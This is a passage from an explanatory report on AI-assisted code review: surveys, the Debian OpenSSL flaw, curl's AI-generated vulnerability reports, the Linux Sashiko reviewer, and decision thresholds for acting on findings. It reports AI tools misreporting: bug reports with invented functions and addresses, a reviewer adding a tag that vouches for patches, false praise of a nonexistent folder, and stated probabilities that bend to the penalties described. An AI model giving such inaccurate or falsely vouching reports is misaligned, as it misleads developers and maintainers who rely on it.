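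The extra difficulty may be a reason for using AI rather than a result of it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. Developers like him might have struggled even more without AI, so the survey can't show that the tools fail to save time, though it does show that using them didn't remove the problem.

AI can speed up each review without reducing the total work if there is more to review. If a review takes 20% less time but the number of pull requests rises by 50%, total reviewing time goes up by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% of respondents found it harder to keep up and 22% found it easier. Oversized pull requests had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%.

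The reported improvement in quality is harder to assess because nobody measured the quality of the reviews. In answer to another question, 47% said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Both answers could be accurate if AI helps people review better than they otherwise could under the same pressure. But reviewers may also think their reviews are better because they report more problems. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers given a GPT-4 review reported more problems but found no more of the ones the researchers had planted.

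Interviewees, who mostly had heavy review loads, said the same mistakes now recurred more often across pull requests, but survey respondents were more likely to say this had become less common. A team's busiest reviewers may therefore experience AI very differently from everyone else.

### Opinions from blogs and Reddit

Developers also discuss AI review in public, without a researcher choosing the questions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) analyses a random sample of 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, drawn from a collection of 38,709. The researchers used a language model to pick out quotations and label the ideas in them. They had it read each text from a neutral, a critical and an appreciative point of view to reduce the effect of its bias. They then identified by hand the causes and effects the writers described.

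The writers largely agreed that fully automated review is faster, but they disagreed about its effect on quality and security. Some said AI reviewers catch real defects, especially those that span several files. Others said the tools notice style problems but miss serious bugs, or give developers false confidence. One writer complained that models report a "critical SQL injection" in safe queries, like the repaired one on the shop's order page.

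Many writers thought polished AI code makes reviewers less careful, because professional-looking code seems less likely to contain mistakes. Others said it made them suspicious, so they read every line. Most of these remarks were about AI-written code, but fluent AI review comments could plausibly have either effect too.

Agarwal and colleagues call their result a theory to test because they studied what people write about review, not how people do it. Vendors and enthusiastic early adopters write a disproportionate share of these texts, and AI may have written some of them. A claim that appears in fifty posts may also come from a single source.

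In the researchers' own analysis of GitHub records, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the 14% for human-written ones, which complicates the common complaint that people have stopped reviewing AI-written code. But a single click on "Approve" counts as a review, so the records can't show whether people were reading the code carefully.

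### Trials at Ericsson and WirelessCar

The telecoms company Ericsson asked its own experts to assess an AI code review tool it had built. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) first showed eight experienced developers the tool's reviews of ten Java functions. The developers made 6 positive, 8 neutral and 10 negative comments. Some of the negative comments were about reviews that were irrelevant or completely wrong.

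Nine developers then had access to the tool for 15 days. Four said it saved them time, and three found it not very effective. Only two used it regularly, and another two tried it once. When asked what was lacking in unsatisfactory reviews, four said the reviews sometimes just explained the code, three said the reviews focused on irrelevant areas, and two said the reviews were factually incorrect.

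Ramesh and colleagues call the results encouraging, which seems generous, since a trial of nine people is too small to support much of a conclusion either way. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share who saved time would run from about 14% to 79%, which includes the 68% who reported faster reviews in the much larger survey. Ericsson's tool also relied on small, older models, such as Code Llama, and gave them only the function around each change.

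*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a review tool at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Developers generally preferred to let the AI lead the review, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the pull request was. Newman and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom relied more on AI to understand changes that were large or in unfamiliar code. Developers most need help with these changes, but they are also least able to tell when an AI comment on them is wrong.

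### Who is accountable for an AI review

A colleague who approves a pull request usually shares responsibility for any problems it causes. *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) examines what happens to this shared responsibility when a language model reviews the code. The researchers interviewed 16 software engineers in late 2023 and early 2024, then held four focus groups of five or six people. Each group spent an hour on reviews by other participants and an hour on reviews by a model.

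When people reviewed each other's code, they began to talk about its quality as a shared responsibility. One participant said that once he approves something, "I'm also on the line". This changed when the model did the reviewing. The same participant said he would take its suggestions less seriously because "you cannot hold the model accountable", and another said that the author would be the only person responsible. Others expected to feel less accountable because they had no reputation to protect in front of a machine.

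Authors who feel solely responsible have a reason to check every finding, but authors who owe the AI reviewer no explanation can easily dismiss a correct one. One participant said he might ignore the model's suggestions unless the issue was very big. Poor quality doesn't fully explain this attitude, since participants mostly thought the model's reviews were good, though some objected that it couldn't see the rest of the code.

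Alami and colleagues had the model replace the human reviewers, whereas many teams now use an AI reviewer alongside human ones. A person who approves code after an AI review might feel less responsible because something else has already checked it, but the focus groups didn't test this. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed described how a reviewer can avoid responsibility by saying that the AI is complaining, and the code's author can avoid it by saying that the AI wrote the code.

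AI reviews also spare code authors some awkwardness. In *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025) showed 20 engineers reviews of their own code by peers and by ChatGPT. The engineers found criticism from peers harder to handle emotionally, but ChatGPT's comments were long and took more effort to understand. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for reviews that matched the engineers' preferences, such as a clear structure and a neutral tone, the engineers found them easier to process and seemed more willing to adopt the advice. This could be a problem if it also makes them more willing to accept wrong findings, which can be just as clear and polite as correct ones.

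Holding someone accountable for each decision might reduce over-reliance on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors. One of the texts collected by Agarwal and colleagues recommends banning "the AI did it" as an excuse, because code authors then know they are responsible for the result.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle. Their willingness to review one depended partly on whether a person would answer questions about it and take responsibility for the code after the merge. The paper also cites a study of 1,000 popular GitHub projects, in which 118 had a policy on AI contributions and 74% of those policies required a human to be involved.

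## Cases in which a tool was wrongly followed or wrongly dismissed

Surveys show what developers think of AI reviewers, but rarely how someone reached a particular bad decision. Debian, curl and the Linux kernel do most of their work in public, so anyone can follow a decision through the emails and bug reports. A single case can show how a mistake happened and what would have prevented it, but not how often such mistakes happen. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because people write far more about disasters than about warnings that someone handled well.

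### A correct warning in Debian

From September 2006 to May 2008, Debian distributed a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that produced predictable keys. A developer had introduced the flaw while responding to a correct warning from Valgrind, a tool that monitors a running program and reports memory errors. Valgrind is not AI and didn't propose the faulty fix, but developers could easily make a similar mistake when responding to a correct finding from an AI reviewer.

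OpenSSL makes keys from a pool of random data, which it fills from sources such as the operating system's random number generator. As Cox (2008) explains in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, OpenSSL sometimes added a whole block of memory to the pool after filling only part of it. The rest was uninitialised and held whatever an earlier operation had left there. OpenSSL's developers did this on purpose, since extra data can't make the pool more predictable. But most programs that read uninitialised memory do so by mistake, so Valgrind, a memory-checking tool, reported it.

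The warnings led to two places in one file, lines 247 and 467, which contain the same instruction:

```
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

Lines 247 and 467 use the same instruction to mix the contents of `buf` into the pool. A setting lets developers leave out line 467 when they use Purify, a similar memory checker. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) describes how the instruction's effects differ between the two places. Line 467 is in the function that hands out random data, and it adds whatever the caller's memory already contained, which contributes little randomness. Line 247 is in the function that the rest of the program uses to add random data to the pool, and without that line the function adds nothing.

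On May 1, 2006, the package's Debian maintainer asked OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both lines. He said he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG", the random number generator. Someone with an OpenSSL email address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second person reported that he had used the Purify setting, which removes only line 467, and had seen no more warnings about OpenSSL. This suggested that line 247 could stay, but he also supported the change, apparently thinking it removed just one line.

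Cox reads both replies as permission, though he agreed with a reader that the first reply might have approved only a temporary change for debugging. The maintainer and the person advising him may therefore have been discussing different changes.

Debian closed the bug report on May 14, according to Debian's *marked as done (valgrind-clean the RNG)* (2006). But the maintainer had edited the wrong copy of the file, one that Debian didn't compile, as Kinkhorst (2008) points out in *DSA 1571 vulnerability first introduced in 0.9.8c-1*. The warnings must have continued, and running Valgrind again would have shown this. Debian applied the change to the right file in a new version in September.

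After that, the only unpredictable input left to the pool was the process ID, a number from 1 to 32,767 that the operating system gives each running program. For any type and size of SSH key, which people use to log in to other computers, there were only 32,767 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Roeckx (2008), in *bad debian openssl and -rand option*, adds that the keys also varied with a few features of the machine, but that users could not get anything random into the generator.

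Debian's advisory of May 13, 2008, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), told users to replace every key made with the faulty versions. Servers that had never run Debian could also be vulnerable, because an attacker could guess one of these keys and log in to any server where its owner had registered it.

### The question that would have stopped the change

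Valgrind correctly reported that OpenSSL read uninitialised memory, but this didn't mean that the line reading it had no other use. Someone needed to ask what each line did when the memory had been filled properly. Line 467 did almost nothing in that case, but line 247 supplied the random data.

To answer that question, a developer had to look at the function containing each line and find out what calls it. The maintainer's message didn't name the functions. Cox thinks naming them might have helped, but that a few more lines of code would not have, because the two places look so similar. Hudson (2008), in *The actual change*, admits that he missed the difference when he first read the diff, even though he was reading it because of a serious vulnerability.

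Ben Laurie, a member of OpenSSL's core team, responded with the maxim "never fix a bug you don't understand", quoted in *The perils of security tools*. That is good advice, but the maintainer had said that he didn't understand the code and had asked people who should have understood it. Cox suspects that they answered without opening the file. Their approval looked like an expert second opinion but added almost no evidence. Similarly, the models in CRBugBench added none when they believed a comment in Selenium's code without checking it.

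According to Cox, the maintainer also turned down a correct fix proposed by the person who reported the warnings to Debian. The maintainer argued that other parts of the program caused the same warning, so the fault had to be in the function they all shared. Cox calls this reasoning incorrect but understandable.

Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch the mistake, because the output of any one program still looked random. The problem only appeared when people compared keys from many programs. If all 32,767 keys are equally likely, the chance of at least one repeat among *n* keys is roughly:

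1 − e^(−*n*² / (2 × 32,767))

The chance that at least two keys match reaches 50% at about 213 keys. Comparing keys from a few hundred Debian machines would probably have exposed the flaw, but nobody had a reason to do so. Luciano Bello, who discovered it, was generating prime numbers for something else and noticed duplicates, according to readers' comments under Cox's article.

### Invented vulnerabilities at curl

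The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program, received so many worthless AI-written reports that they had good reason to stop reading them. The reports came from outsiders who had searched curl's existing code, not from a tool that reviewed pull requests. But the maintainers, much like a reviewer, had to decide whether to believe a finding and whether to accept its fix.

curl used to pay for confirmed vulnerabilities. Over six years it paid $86,000 for 78 of them, or about $1,100 each, according to Open Source Security's *curl vs ai with daniel stenberg* (2025). One AI-written report included debugging output for functions that don't exist, with made-up memory addresses. A report like this can take hours to disprove, and maintainers often drop their other work to investigate because a real vulnerability could be urgent.

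Other reports were less obviously wrong. *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, a summary of a talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, mentions false alarms about common functions such as `strcpy`. This function copies text without checking that it fits, so it is dangerous if the text can be too long. Finding `strcpy` in the code doesn't show that the text can be too long.

By late 2025, rejecting every AI-assisted report would have been a mistake. Stenberg (2025), in his regular email *Daniel's week*, describes a December week in which curl received six reports. Two were clearly "AI slop", his term for worthless AI output, and one turned out to be a real problem. At the time, curl had three confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, all found by people using AI tools. Stenberg had also begun trying two AI reviewers on his own pull requests.

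### From slop to a flood of accurate reports

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Some slop still arrived in February, as Stenberg noted in his email of February 12, 2026, but he says that it has practically disappeared since the spring. The number of reports kept rising. In May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. The maintainers were so tired that they took no vulnerability reports at all in July.

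Some people urged Stenberg to ignore anything produced with AI. He refused, arguing that a real vulnerability threatens curl's users no matter who or what found it. A vulnerability from this autumn supports his view. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a flaw that the curl project rated "high", a rating it had given only twice since 2021. Luna Tong at Anthropic had found it with the company's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities.

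The flaw could make curl use already-released memory while uploading data to a malicious server. In the worst case, the server could run its own code on the user's computer. Stenberg thinks a crash is much more likely, because a full attack depends on several conditions that are hard to meet. The report included a packaged copy of the whole set-up, so the maintainers could watch the attack work. If they had dismissed it as slop, users would have remained exposed until somebody else reported the flaw.

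### Forty-five findings from one scan

After curl formally joined the OSS Scanner programme, Anthropic sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. The table shows the maintainers' decisions, as Stenberg reports them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
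| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's findings, 11% were vulnerabilities and 91% were real problems of some kind. A team might switch the scanner off and lose 36 bug fixes if it looked only at the first figure, or treat each report as a security emergency if it looked only at the second.

Earlier AI-assisted searches had also produced exaggerated results. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, gave the curl project a list of 22 issues. According to Stenberg's email of June 12, 2026, the project confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

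The maintainers made these judgments themselves, and they had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, partly because they were overloaded. Under the old standard, the share would probably have been higher than 11%. Stenberg adds that many of the bugs are theoretical and no user has ever encountered them.

The completely wrong finding described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw and recommended an inferior method that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers knew the correct behaviour and rejected the finding. Someone less familiar with the code might have applied the fix because 41 of the other 44 findings were real. The scanner's good record was a reason to take the finding seriously, but it couldn't show whether this fix was safe.

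The scanner's suggested fixes were generally weaker than its findings. Stenberg says a few were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix.

### What separated good reports from bad ones

Neither the use of AI nor a report's length or polish distinguishes good reports from bad ones. Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI. The invented reports were long and detailed, and the accurate ones still run to hundreds of lines.

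The clearest difference is whether the maintainers could check the evidence themselves. A search of curl's code would show that the functions in the invented report didn't exist. Recent reports often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem, which a maintainer can run to see what curl does. But a reproducer can't show how much the problem matters. The scanner included reproducers with its findings, most of which were ordinary bugs.

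The reason the reports improved is less clear, because AI models got better and curl stopped paying rewards within the same few months. But daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another post by Stenberg, says dozens of other projects reported the same trend in an informal poll. This suggests that the end of curl's rewards was not the main cause.

Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. Maintainers first label each report for assessment, then either give it a severity or treat it as an ordinary bug. Anyone can comment, and the maintainers will reconsider a verdict if someone makes a convincing case, so a wrong dismissal can be reversed. Reports of high or critical severity stay private, and curl offers no rewards for any report. Stenberg concedes that attackers will learn of minor vulnerabilities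 before curl has released a fix, and that each report will take no less work, though he hopes more people will share it.

### AI review in the Linux kernel

In March 2026, Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, an AI reviewer that comments on every patch (a proposed code change) emailed to the main Linux kernel mailing list. He tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed, and it found 53% of them, according to *The Sashiko patch-review system*, LinuxBot's copy of a notice from the Linux news site LWN. Like the CRBugBench results, this figure measures recall and leaves out false positives.

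The kernel's developers disagree about the false positives. Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory management code, wanted to hold patches until Sashiko had commented and their authors had replied. Lorenzo Stoakes, who also works on that code, asked him to wait. According to LWN, Stoakes liked the tool but found it too noisy to build into the process, and David Hildenbrand agreed with him about the false positives.

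Morton pointed out that about 60% of Sashiko's reviews identified a real bug. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports Stoakes's reply that this figure counts reviews, not comments. Suppose every review contains three comments. If all three are correct in each successful review, 60% of all comments are correct, but if only one is, the share falls to 20%.

*Sashiko*, an article about the tool, reports a much better figure than Morton's from the tool's developers. Based on a limited manual check, they put false positives "well within 20 percent range", most of them debatable. The two figures are consistent only if they count different things. Morton was counting real bugs, whereas the developers may also have counted fair comments that didn't concern a bug.

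In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on LWN, Paolo Bonzini (2026) says that Sashiko found six things worth changing in a recent set of his patches. Some were small bugs, and others were places where the code needed a better explanation. In a later comment, he argues that even a false positive can be useful if it shows that the code is easy to misread. He admits that he may be too optimistic, since he hadn't used the tool much.

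Bonzini thinks Sashiko is ready for authors of complex changes but not for maintainers. This may be the best way to settle the dispute. An author reads one review of code they know well and can usually tell quickly whether a comment is right. A maintainer would have to judge comments on everybody's patches, so the same error rate would take up far more time. The error rate may also fall. A developer of the tool wrote in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that Chris Mason, whose prompts Sashiko builds on, had improved AI reviews for several parts of the kernel by reading developers' replies and adjusting the prompts, and that the other parts still needed the same work.

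By May, Sashiko was also approving patches. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected when it added a tag that human reviewers use to vouch for a patch. He complained that Sashiko's comments were often wrong or misleading, and said that a bot can't vouch for a patch at all. His second objection would apply even to an accurate tool, because the tag signals to other developers that a person has taken responsibility for the review.

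Mistaken review comments can make code worse as well as waste time. A reader's comment on LWN, *False positive identification rate* (iabervon, 2026), points out that a tool could catch half of all bugs and still do net harm if developers introduced more bugs than it caught by acting on its mistaken comments. Acting on a correct warning can also do harm, as when a Debian maintainer introduced a serious vulnerability in response to one.

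## Calculating when a finding is worth acting on

Whether it makes sense for a reviewer to act on a finding without checking it depends on how likely the finding is to be right and how many hours of work each outcome would lead to. The numbers in the worked examples were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any real tool.

### The chance that a finding is right

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes under review are vulnerable. An AI reviewer flags 70% of the vulnerable changes (its recall) and 10% of the sound ones.

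| | Vulnerable | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Clean report | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 findings are right, or 27%. The tool does fairly well on both kinds of change, but there are 19 sound changes for every vulnerable one, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false findings than true ones. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. If *b* is the share of changes that are vulnerable, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound changes that the tool flags, the chance that a finding is right is:

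*p* = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A clean report lowers the risk that a change is vulnerable from 5% to 1.7% (15 of 870).

Reducing false alarms raises precision far more than improving recall does. If the tool flagged 1% of sound changes instead of 10%, it would produce about 10 false findings and precision would rise to 79%. Perfect recall with the original false alarm rate would raise precision only to 34%.

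The formula also explains why a tool's precision on a benchmark may not carry over to a team's own pull requests. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on finding vulnerabilities with static analysis, gives an example in which precision falls from 82% to 33% when the share of code that is vulnerable drops from half to a tenth, even though the tool is equally good in both cases.

The 27% figure applies if each flagged change has one finding and any finding on a vulnerable change identifies the real vulnerability. AI reviewers often flag vulnerable code for the wrong reason, so the true figure is probably lower.

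### The threshold for acting without a check

Let *L* be the loss that a correct finding lets the team avoid, *F* the cost of making the fix, and *H* the harm of changing code that was sound. If the finding is right, acting on it gains *L* − *F*. If it is wrong, acting costs *H* + *F*. Acting beats ignoring the finding when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

*p* × (*L* − *F*) > (1 − *p*) × (*H* + *F*)

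Multiplying this out and collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*H* + *F*) ÷ (*L* + *H*)

For a security finding with *L* = 200, *H* = 10 and *F* = 1, the threshold is 11/210, or 5%. A finding with a 27% chance of being right is well above it. For a style comment with *L* = 0.5, *H* = 10 and *F* = 0.2, the threshold is 10.2/10.5, or 97%.

*L* is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If an attack would take up 2,000 hours and has a one in ten chance of occurring before anyone else finds the flaw, *L* is 200 hours.

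The style threshold is high because *H* is large, as it might be for a function that other teams' code calls by name. If the function is private to one file and *H* is only 0.1, the threshold falls to 50%. When the fix costs more than the loss it prevents, the threshold is above 100%, and the finding isn't worth acting on even if it is certain to be correct.

Doctors use the same reasoning. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that a doctor may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Doctors usually weigh these harms by intuition, and code reviewers presumably do too.

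The formula assumes that the fix works and does no harm. If the author of the shop's invoice page applies the suggested login check, the team spends *F* and avoids none of *L*. A fix like the one in Debian is worse because it adds a new loss.

The formula also puts every harm on one scale. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) criticises the original medical model for leaving out the decision-maker's values. A team may similarly refuse to set a fixed rate for trading leaked customer addresses against programmers' hours.

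### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check costs *V* and always shows whether the finding is right. The reviewer who checks pays *V* every time and then makes only the fixes that are needed, for an expected gain of *p* × (*L* − *F*) − *V*. Comparing this with the two alternatives gives two conditions:

- Checking beats acting at once if *V* < (1 − *p*) × (*H* + *F*), the expected cost of changing sound code.
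- Checking beats ignoring the finding if *V* < *p* × (*L* − *F*), the expected gain from a correct fix.

For the security finding at *p* = 27%, the first limit is 0.73 × 11, or about 8 hours, and the second is 0.27 × 199, or about 54 hours. A check is therefore the best of the three choices if it takes less than 8 hours. Checking all 130 findings for one hour each would take 130 hours and save the 1,045 hours the team would otherwise spend on 95 needless changes.

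With the better tool, whose findings are right 79% of the time, checking a finding is worth at most 2.3 hours. For the style comment at *p* = 27%, checking is worth about five minutes, because there is little to gain. A reviewer can reasonably ignore that comment unless they can check it at a glance.

The two conditions also give the range of *p* in which a particular check is worth doing. For the security finding, a one-hour check is worthwhile when *p* is between about 0.5% and 91%. Below that range the reviewer should ignore the finding, and above it they should make the fix without checking. Pauker and Kassirer derived similar limits for medical tests, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* calls the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold.

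The same calculation applies after a clean report. If a careful human security review would find half of the remaining vulnerabilities, it is worth spending up to 1.7% × 50% × 199 hours, or 1.7 hours, on that review, compared with 5 hours if no tool had checked the change. A human review is therefore still worthwhile after a clean report, but it should be shorter.

These limits apply to each finding separately, but people don't judge findings in isolation. According to *RealVuln* (2026), industry experience suggests that developers stop trusting a tool when its false positive rate exceeds roughly 30%. A team could be right to check every finding at 27% precision, but its developers might already have stopped reading them.

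### Where lost attention costs most

An AI reviewer can also reduce the number of bugs found, if people search less because of it. Suppose the tool finds a share *t* of some class of bugs and the human reviewer finds a share *h*. If their misses are independent, together they find:

1 − (1 − *t*) × (1 − *h*)

With *t* = 10% and *h* = 50%, the total is 55%. If the human relaxes and finds only 20%, the total falls to 28%, below the 50% the human found alone. The table shows the same fall in attention with better tools.

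| Share the tool finds | Together, if the human still finds 50% | Together, if the human finds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 28% |
| 40% | 70% | 52% |
| 70% | 85% | 76% |

Over-reliance does the most harm when the tool is weakest. The pair does worse than the human alone once the human's share drops below (*h* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*). For the weakest tool in the table, that threshold is 44%, so a drop of six points cancels the tool's benefit. With the strongest tool, the pair would do better than the human alone even if the human stopped looking for that class of bug.

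The same tool can be good at finding one class of vulnerability and bad at finding another. In the test by Chen and colleagues, CodeRabbit did much worse on missing checks than on other vulnerabilities. A reviewer who trusts it equally on both because it is good overall will do worst on missing checks.

The review of instruction files for AI agents, such as `AGENTS.md`, is an extreme case. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that the AI reviewers OpenCode and Claude raised 3.9% and 3.2% of the problems that humans had flagged in such files. In one file, a human objected to a mention of an old `services/` folder that didn't exist. OpenCode praised the file for using the correct folder "rather than the legacy `services/` directory". Such praise could cause a human reviewer to miss more problems than if the AI had made no comment. If the AI finds 4% of the problems and a human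 normally finds half, a drop of more than about two percentage points in the human's share outweighs what the AI adds.

The fall from 50% to 20% is invented, and the experiments on code review don't establish the size of the real one. People may not notice the fall in themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent and rated their confidence in the final solution. Their confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 rated tasks where they missed a silent defect. Time was a better signal. Tasks with a resolved defect took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 for the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

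Assuming that the tool and the human miss errors independently also tends to overstate the tool's benefit. Yang and colleagues report a combined detection rate of 82.1% for Opus 5 and human reviewers, while independence would give 86%. If the human would have found everything the tool finds, the tool adds nothing, and any attention the human loses by using it makes the review worse.

### Uncertain base rates and costs

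The value of *p* depends heavily on the share of changes that are vulnerable, which few teams know. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Claude Opus 5.5, at its medium effort setting, rejected 29 of 55 wrong patches to the web framework Django and 2 of 35 correct ones. The table applies those rejection rates to three base rates to show how much *p* varies.

| Share of incoming patches that are wrong | Rejections that are right | Accepted patches that are correct |
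|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 97% |
| 16.7% | 65% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 67% |

The middle row uses the share of apparently successful AI-written Django patches that failed stronger tests. Without review, 83% of accepted patches would be correct, so review raises that share by only about eight points. The error rates are uncertain because, for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original request may not require what the failing test checks.

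A team doesn't need the base rate if it estimates *p* directly from findings it has already checked. Published figures offer a rough starting point. For *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) asked experts to assess 150 comments from AI reviewers, of which the experts judged that 60.7% identified real issues. Two of the researchers work for companies that sell AI reviewers. The 60.7% figure covers all kinds of comment, so it may be far off for a rare kind such as SQL injection.

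A finding still needs to be checked when developers don't respond to it. In the same study's data, more than half of the merged pull requests that an AI reviewer had commented on showed no human activity afterwards.

A quick check is often the right choice over a wide range of estimates. If 0.5% of changes were vulnerable, instead of 5%, a finding from the first example would have a 3.4% chance of being right. That is below the 5% threshold for acting, so acting at once would no longer be worthwhile. But a check would still be worth up to 6.8 hours, and a one-hour check would be the best choice at either base rate.

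Estimates of *L* are similarly suspect if they come from the tool's own severity rating. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) found that every model tested overstated vulnerability severity more often than it understated it. If the true loss in the security example were 20 hours instead of 200, the threshold for acting would rise from 5% to 37%, above the finding's 27%. Checking the finding would still be worthwhile if it took less than about five hours.

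### Checks that make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the check is always right. In *CR-Bench-v2*, three experts and a model sorted 60 review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and the experts found this difficult.

A check that dismisses true findings can be worse than no check. Suppose it catches every false finding but wrongly dismisses a share *m* of the true ones. Compared with acting at once, it saves (1 − *p*) × (*H* + *F*) and loses *m* × *p* × (*L* − *F*). For the security finding at *p* = 27%, the check saves 8 hours and loses *m* × 54 hours. If it dismisses more than 15% of the true findings, the team would do better to fix everything the tool reports, even if the check takes no time.

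Some automated checks exceed that limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested methods that use a language model to choose which static analysis warnings to discard. With GPT-5.5, these methods missed between 27.5% and 45.0% of the confirmed bugs. The paper's alternative uses the model to prepare the relevant code for a precise static analyser, which then checks whether the reported error can occur.

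The result depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. Dismissing a valid style comment does almost no harm, so a rough filter that removes most of the noise is worth using for such comments.

### Using a model's stated confidence

Many AI reviewers can attach a confidence score to each finding, which a human reviewer might be tempted to use as *p*. Anthropic's open-source security reviewer and the tool described in *DeputyDev* (2025) already drop comments whose score falls below a cutoff.

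A score is calibrated if findings scored at 80% are right 80% of the time, but a calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns about 70% to every review. If it is right 70% of the time, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help anyone decide which findings to check.

The most direct evidence on code review is discouraging. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) asked four AI reviewers for the probability that a patch would fail its tests, and half of the 720 patches did. The paper measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. After correction for systematic over- or underconfidence, the four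 reviewers scored between 0.222 and 0.250, so the worst was no better than a constant 50%. None of them could run code or open other files, which current review agents can do.

The stated probabilities also changed when only the relative seriousness of the errors changed. Kudum and colleagues told the reviewers that accepting a bad patch was ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, and gave them the matching threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%. This should change the decision but not the probability, since the patch is the same. The probabilities moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although for one reviewer, DeepSeek, this may have been ordinary variation between runs. In a separate test, the researchers attached their own "clear" or "warning" signal to each patch, and Mistral's model repeated the threshold as its probability in 37 of the 80 cases marked "clear".

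In the main test, when the penalty was higher, all four reviewers did worse than if they had rejected every patch. GPT-5.5 had the largest losses, although it had given the most accurate probabilities when asked about risk alone. Its losses fell by more than two thirds when ordinary code applied the same threshold to the probabilities it had given under equal penalties. Teams should therefore ask a model how likely a problem is without mentioning the penalties for mistakes, and apply the threshold themselves.

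Other studies found the scores more useful. In *EET* (2026), patches that a model scored above 90 out of 100 passed their tests 63.6% to 92.6% of the time, depending on the agent and model, while those below 40 passed 8.7% to 13.8%. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) found that a higher confidence cutoff increased the precision of small models' verdicts on code. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of patches. Kudum and colleagues used one good and one bad patch for each problem, so a reviewer gained nothing from recognising which problems were easy.

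Even in the favourable results, a score above 90 could mean a 64% chance of success. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. A high score on a complicated change therefore deserves less weight than the same score on a simple one.

A team can estimate *p* from its own record instead of using the stated score. If 60 of the last 100 findings with a score of 90% proved right, *p* is about 60%. In the security example, a reviewer who couldn't check the finding would fix the code at either figure. But a check is worth up to 1.1 hours at 90% and up to 4.4 hours at 60%, so a reviewer who believed the stated score would skip some worthwhile checks.

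## How to check a finding and decide whether to override it

A check is only useful if it could show that the finding is wrong. Rereading a comment to see whether it sounds right isn't enough, because AI reviewers' wrong comments often sound right too. The steps below start with the one that takes the least effort, and a reviewer can stop as soon as one settles the question.

| Step | What the reviewer does | What it can rule out |
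|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate | Rewrites the comment as a claim that could be false | Vague warnings and matters of taste |
| 2. Trace | Names an input that would cause the problem and follows it through the code | Problems that no real input can cause |
| 3. Look for what the tool missed | Searches for a guard, a setting or a written requirement | Findings that overlook a protection or assume a rule nobody set |
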